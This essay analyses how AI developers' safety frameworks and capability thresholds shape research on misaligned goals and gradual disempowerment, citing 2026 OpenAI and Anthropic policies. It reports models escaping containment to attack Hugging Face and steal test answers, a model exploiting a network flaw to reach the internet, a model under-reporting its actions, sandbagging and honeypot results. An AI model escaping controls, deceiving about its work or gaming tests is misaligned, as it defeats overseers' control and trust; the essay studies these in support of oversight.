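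OpenAI ties protection against misaligned models to its High threshold for cyber. OpenAI reasons that a model good at hacking might get past the barriers and monitors that constrain it, and the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. High ability in biology requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, while High ability in self-improvement requires only security controls.

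There is some evidence that this link works. When OpenAI determined in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it watches. That is a lot to spend on watching a company's own models, and a finding about cyber ability caused part of it. (The Hugging Face incident prompted much of the rest, so the threshold can't take all the credit.)

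This approach fails if a model becomes dangerous before it crosses the threshold. One remedy is to leave a buffer by requiring the protections when a model gets close to the threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment essay suggests. Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI doesn't mention a buffer, although it does say it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. A buffer won't help if the model can deliberately do badly on the test. The weakest models can't do that convincingly, but it isn't clear at what point a developer should stop trusting a low score.

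The threshold might also not cover the dangerous ability. A model that helps write code for its successor could plant a flaw without being able to hack into anything. Stein-Perlman would have liked High ability in self-improvement to require protection against misaligned models too. No such threshold would help with gradual disempowerment, which could result from harmless abilities in models that follow instructions.

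### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Critics, including the Midas Project, said that OpenAI should therefore have added safeguards against misalignment but hadn't. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out many steps without human direction. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown this autonomy.

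The framework's wording slightly favours the critics. In the safeguards column for High cyber ability, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" come from the column that describes the risk. OpenAI can answer that the safeguards are meant to address that risk. It can also cite the entry for long-range autonomy, where a report on misalignment safeguards is a "potential response" if the model also has High ability in any tracked category. That entry would be redundant for cyber if High cyber ability alone were enough to require the safeguards.

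On either reading, OpenAI might have been excused from most of the work if the model lacked autonomy. Under the framework, "lack of autonomous capability" is one possible argument that a model is safe from misalignment. But OpenAI didn't have to produce anything on its own reading, while on the critics' reading it would have had to write down that argument, with evidence, and its Safety Advisory Group would have had to assess it.

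Long-range autonomy is a research category, so it has no threshold. OpenAI promises to publish information about its tests for tracked categories but, as Stein-Perlman points out, not for research categories. If OpenAI's reading is right, crossing a measurable threshold triggers safeguards against misaligned goals only when the model also has an ability that OpenAI hasn't said how to measure. An outsider who knew the model's cyber score still couldn't tell whether those safeguards were required.

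Stein-Perlman had written ten months earlier, when the framework came out, that it was unclear whether the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI could have clarified this in one sentence before it had a model to release.

The Midas Project raised the question again in July, after OpenAI's models had reportedly operated independently for days during the Hugging Face attack. Its founder told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. By then the disagreement about how to read the framework mattered less, because the models seemed to meet both conditions, though outsiders learned this from the attack rather than from a test.

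Stein-Perlman has other criticisms that would apply even if the condition were clear. OpenAI says the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but not how sure it must be that they do. It also lists several arguments it could use to show that a model is safe, without saying how many it needs. Two are that the model applies human values and that it follows instructions, and OpenAI seems to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence for both. Stein-Perlman thinks this is weak evidence against scheming, because a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. He does consider the 2025 framework better than the 2023 version, which had only one sentence on alignment.

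So developers can use capability thresholds to decide when to start protecting against misaligned goals, but not to judge whether they have done enough. For that, they still need the research that critics say they are neglecting.

### Skills that carry over

Work on measurable risks may also reduce other risks. The Carnegie Endowment essay argues that many threats require similar protections, some of which will probably help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. Its example is security for model weights. A limit on how fast data can leave a company's computers slows a foreign spy and would equally slow a model trying to copy itself elsewhere.

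Anthropic's plans are a good example of this overlap. For its threshold on automated research, it promises to gather logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, concerning behaviour by insiders, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It counts AI systems as insiders, along with people. A team that learned to spot an employee copying files could use some of the same tools to spot a model doing so.

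OpenAI responded similarly to the cyber risk from Astra. It strengthened the isolation of programs that run model-written code, so that one compromised program alone would not give access to the internet. That makes it harder for a model to attack outside systems, whether or not someone told it to.

These examples all involve containing or monitoring a model. Biological safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers are less useful, because a filter for questions about toxins won't detect a model that is lying about its code. Little of this work seems likely to help with gradual disempowerment.

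Work on misaligned goals can also help with misuse. A monitor built to catch a misaligned model hacking its way out of a test might also catch a criminal using the model to hack someone else. If each kind of work helps the other equally, the overlap isn't a reason to start with either. It makes a bad division of effort less harmful, which helps the defenders' case, but it doesn't show that the current division is good.

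At present, the evidence for this argument is mostly that companies expect to reuse the same protections. Better evidence would be a finding that researchers who had built misuse safeguards made faster progress on monitoring misaligned models than similar researchers who hadn't.

### Risks that belong elsewhere

A framework doesn't have to cover everything a company cares about. Anthropic calls its policy "only one part of our overall approach to safety" and says it isn't meant to be comprehensive. It cites its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society as ways it addresses other concerns. OpenAI says much the same about its Preparedness Framework, which it reserves for the most severe harms. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives persuasion as an example of a risk that OpenAI handles by other means.

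Keeping a framework short has a practical benefit. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the central measures against the catastrophic risks it considers most important. If the policy covered thirty more risks, staff might treat all of them as a formality, including the bioweapons threshold, which has demonstrably changed what the company does.

For risks that build up through many small incidents, noticing a problem and reacting may also work better than trying to predict it. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. Early cases would probably lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses became enormous, so an advance commitment to delay such a model might be unnecessary. The Carnegie Endowment essay says if-then commitments are "not a good fit for all risks", especially risks of this kind.

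This is probably the best reason for leaving gradual disempowerment out of frameworks, but the comparison with fraud is imperfect. Fraud victims complain to their banks, which lose money if they do nothing. The early stages of disempowerment might look like prosperity, and the companies best placed to react could be profiting from it. People might also not notice until they had lost much of their ability to respond. Waiting for incidents is reasonable only if someone is watching for them and could still respond.

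For the same reason, saying that a risk belongs elsewhere isn't enough unless someone is working on it there. For persuasion, OpenAI can point to its investigations of influence operations. Anthropic can point to its study of disempowering conversations, which shows that its research goes beyond the risks in its policy. But that study measured only part of the problem, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what result would require the company to change anything.

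Work outside a framework also tends to have less protection when a company is busy. Anthropic's policy makes an officer responsible for carrying it out, including making sure it has enough resources. It also requires regular reports and a roughly annual outside check on whether the company has followed its main procedures. If a team outside the policy lost half its staff, these procedures might not reveal it. To help outsiders trust its division of labour, a company could publish who is working on each serious risk its framework leaves out, how many people they have, and what decisions they can influence.

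## Creating demand for research without a numerical threshold

If test scores determine which safety work gets done, developers could correct for this by committing to safety work regardless of scores. They have tried lists of topics to study, public goals, written arguments for safety, and budgets set in advance. These commitments are useful only if something prompts people to do the work and someone else can check whether they did it.

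### Research categories

OpenAI has promised to study its research categories, the risks it thinks could be severe but doesn't yet track. It decides for itself which risks belong on the list and how much work on them is enough. Its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee oversee the framework as a whole, but a launch doesn't have to wait for progress on a research category.

One of these categories, undermining safeguards, now has some published results. In September 2026, OpenAI described a test in which an automatic reviewer blocks an AI agent's action. The agent can stop, look for a safer way, try again with a similar command, or exploit a bad configuration to get around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it. Another test uses "honeypots", which are tempting but off-limits targets. Testers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked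 the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

These tests measure what a model tends to do, which is what critics want developers to study. As with similar tests, a model may recognise a honeypot, and OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. The research category may have done little to prompt these tests, since OpenAI based the honeypots on a real attack by its own agents. Its exploratory tiers for loss of control, which cover long periods of independent work, come from a document it wrote to meet legal requirements. In both cases, OpenAI already had its list of research categories, but visible progress came after outside pressure.

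### Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports

Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company is falling short. It hopes this will create pressure to do work that requires sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with commercial priorities. That fits Karnofsky's impression that a public goal influenced people at Anthropic more than the threat of a pause did.

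Some of the roadmap's goals are much easier to check than others. One example Anthropic gave when it introduced the roadmap in February 2026 was to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. This goal has no danger threshold, but outsiders could compare what each side found. The alignment example was to put in place systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, the published principles Anthropic trains it on. Anthropic could introduce such measures and declare the goal met even if Claude's behaviour didn't improve.

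People often object to unmeasured goals because teams can grade themselves too generously, but these goals can also affect staffing. If a team could visibly fail one goal but can always claim to have met another, its manager will probably assign the next researcher to the first, as the multitask model would predict. A roadmap that includes alignment could therefore still pull effort away from it, just as a threshold might.

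A developer can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would count as failure. For example, one team could train a hidden aim into a model and give another team two weeks to find it. If the second team failed, the company would have trouble claiming that its methods for detecting misaligned goals were ready. Anthropic promises similar adversarial tests of its own auditing methods as part of the alignment assessments it plans for the automated research threshold.

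Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering any missed roadmap goals and any changes to safeguards described in the previous report. If the company determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A judgement about misalignment can therefore create a deadline even without a test score, but Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and the deadline applies to publishing the analysis, not to adding safeguards.

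Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. It must get a full outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

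The rules for the review are fairly strict. Reviewers see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreements. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, must approve the reviewers and can request a review at any time. But if the Trust doesn't request one, whether an outside review happens depends mostly on Anthropic's judgement of its models and redactions.

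In February, Anthropic said that its models didn't yet require outside review, though it was running pilots. In November, it declared that it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic could argue that no *model* had crossed the line, because the declaration rested partly on a forecast. However, its plans for this threshold also promise Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert, and they don't make the review conditional on redactions. Counting from August, the next report is due by February 2027, and whether Anthropic publishes a review with it will show how the company interprets that promise.

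### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards relaxed when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

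OpenAI was running that test for a tracked category, and it exposed misaligned behaviour. Work on a measurable risk can evidently reveal something about one that is harder to measure, though this is an inefficient way to find out.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. When it began moving work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, a rare public example of a company doing so.

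Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs. Afterwards, it introduced wider monitoring, in which classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which read the model's actions and available reasoning. This adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, and none of that increase funds research into why models misbehave.

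On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in how OpenAI's systems looked up internet addresses to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The two escapes suggest a weakness in basing the research agenda on incidents, since OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its systems after the July escape and a model still found another way out.

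Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and praises OpenAI for the decision and for being open about it.

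This is the clearest example so far of alignment tests stopping a release. OpenAI didn't need a threshold for misaligned goals, because it could compare the new model with the old one. A rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the last would be easy to understand, and a company could apply it long before it knew how to define a safe level of deception.

Comparing a model with its predecessor has drawbacks, though. If the last model was badly misaligned, the next one could pass while still being dangerous. A model might also do better only because it was better at recognising tests. OpenAI also doesn't treat every decline as a reason to stop. It released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have judged that the model's better behaviour made up for this, but if the rule is unwritten, a company can decide afterwards which declines matter.

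OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so this kind of misalignment may get attention anyway. Customers would be less likely to notice misalignment in a model that behaved well on ordinary tasks while waiting for a chance to act differently.

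### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because a new level of AI ability can bring surprises that make the arguments less rigorous than those for aviation or nuclear power.

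A safety case can prompt research that no test result would have prompted, because the developer has to make the argument before it can train. If the developer has no good evidence for a step in that argument, somebody has to find some.

OpenAI's guidelines ask for evidence about three layers of protection:

- Alignment training: the team looks for tasks that reward cheating and fixes them, and tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
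- Containment: the team secures both the environment the model runs in and the infrastructure around it, then keeps attacking them to find gaps.
- Monitoring: if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But a model that has learned to cheat may also be good at escaping and at hiding from monitors. If an alignment failure raised the chance of each of the other failures to 50%, all three would fail 2.5% of the time, which is 25 times as often. A good safety case therefore has to explain why the layers wouldn't fail together, and that probably requires research on misaligned goals as well as better containment.

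The guidelines also specify who checks the argument. A Chinese account, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that someone else on the team looks for flaws and writes a report, to which the people doing the training must reply. The case then goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Senior leaders' performance reviews depend partly on the safety of the training they oversee. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to publish what it learned.

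This is much more demanding than a promise to study a risk, but it has weaknesses. The three people with vetoes all work for a company that wants to train the model. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

Mowshowitz thinks the list is good, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if something stops the attempt or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This seems right because a failed attempt may reveal as much about a model's aims as a successful one.

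Good procedures may also achieve little if people are in a hurry. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that it rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the culture more than any missing rule and wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants.

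OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and in September that it was working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers protections for research, internal use and public release, as well as incident response. None of its headings mentions a new version of the Preparedness Framework. IT之家 reports from the same post that the safety-case process slows releases, and that a new control system can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has therefore changed its practice considerably, even if it hasn't yet updated its main policy to match.

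### Letting outsiders test the argument

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to place assessors inside the company. Their first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases by focusing on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

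Apollo will have six people there for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of the claims contains a number, but each could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. This largely answers the objection that a company can declare an unmeasured goal met, because Apollo will say publicly whether the evidence supports the company's claim.

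The assessors' access is limited, however. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, republished by Boise State Public Radio). She thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing.

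If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

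These limits matter most for hard-to-measure risks. Outsiders can rerun a hacking test without talking to anyone, but the best evidence about misaligned goals may be an odd result that a researcher noticed and nobody wrote up.

### Did frameworks or incidents prompt the work?

OpenAI named both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber ability as reasons for its August changes. The timing and the stated reasons make it possible to partly separate the two.

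| Change in 2026 | When | Most immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research runs with code or internet tools | July | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | August | Possible Critical cyber ability |
| Pausing reinforcement learning and holding the largest run | August | Both |
| Halting training of the most capable models for 11 days | September | Another escape |
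| Scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Alignment tests |
| Admitting outside assessors | November | Public promises made after the incident |

The framework's measurable threshold did create some of the demand for work on alignment and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Astra hadn't taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI concluded that a model with Critical cyber ability needed safeguards against its own misaligned actions as well as against criminals.

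Still, the incident probably mattered more. Five months before it, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need misalignment safeguards despite its High cyber ability. With Astra, it applied such safeguards broadly, during development and after release. Critical is a higher level than High, so the two cases aren't fully comparable, but OpenAI seems to have become more willing to act after its own models attacked another company. OpenAI told Axios that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a broader tightening as models improved.

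The ideas also predate the incident. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company plans, quotes a developer's promise of an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the developer had reduced them. Developers had therefore described something like a safety case for misalignment, and the incident gave OpenAI a reason to pay for one.

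### Money set aside in advance

A company could instead reserve resources for a neglected subject, so that nobody has to prove the danger first. The best-known attempt was OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. The Superalignment team was to lead the work. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed the team that month.

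The pledge was also less generous than it may sound. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2% of the new total. A pledge to give a share of each year's computing power would have kept pace with growth.

A reserved budget guards directly against displacement, provided the company honours it. But outsiders can't easily check that it does, and a company can relabel ordinary product research as alignment. Spending the money also doesn't guarantee useful results. A company could publish the annual total and let an auditor inspect a sample of projects, which would at least show whether the researchers received what they were promised.

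Public grants don't depend on a company's release schedule, so they can support research that has no test to pass before the next model comes out. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from public, private and charitable funders. However, academics often can't study the internals of the newest models, so grants are a poor replacement for research inside companies.

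### Who would work on gradual disempowerment?

Most of these methods work much better for misaligned goals than for gradual disempowerment. Incidents are unlikely to help, because a slow loss of influence may never produce a single event that alarms people the way the Hugging Face attack did. Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't help if both follow instructions. A safety case for a training run could be completely correct while employers and governments use the resulting model to make people less necessary.

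Anthropic's Risk Reports offer a limited way to press for research on risks that have no numerical threshold. The company must explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, and it defines these to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An outside reviewer could reasonably argue in public that gradual disempowerment qualifies. Anthropic could ignore the argument, and even if it responded, it would not have to begin any research.

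Around 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards each time its models were about to cross a capability threshold. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

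OpenAI's proposal returns to numerical thresholds. Its main measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits.

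Even a well-enforced limit would mostly address AI systems that people can no longer understand. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that competition would push people towards gradual disempowerment even if alignment were solved, because giving AI more authority would remain the locally effective choice. An employer could replace its staff with a model and still monitor everything the model does. Common standards would stop AI companies from undercutting one another on safety, but not ordinary firms from competing to automate.

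Public funding is the most promising source of demand because a funder doesn't have to wait for an incident or identify a single model as responsible. A government could pay its statistics office to track how many important decisions people still make and can still reverse, and fund researchers outside the AI companies to interpret the results. To keep the findings from being ignored, it could require ministers to respond to them in parliament every year, as some governments already must do for independent reports on climate policy.
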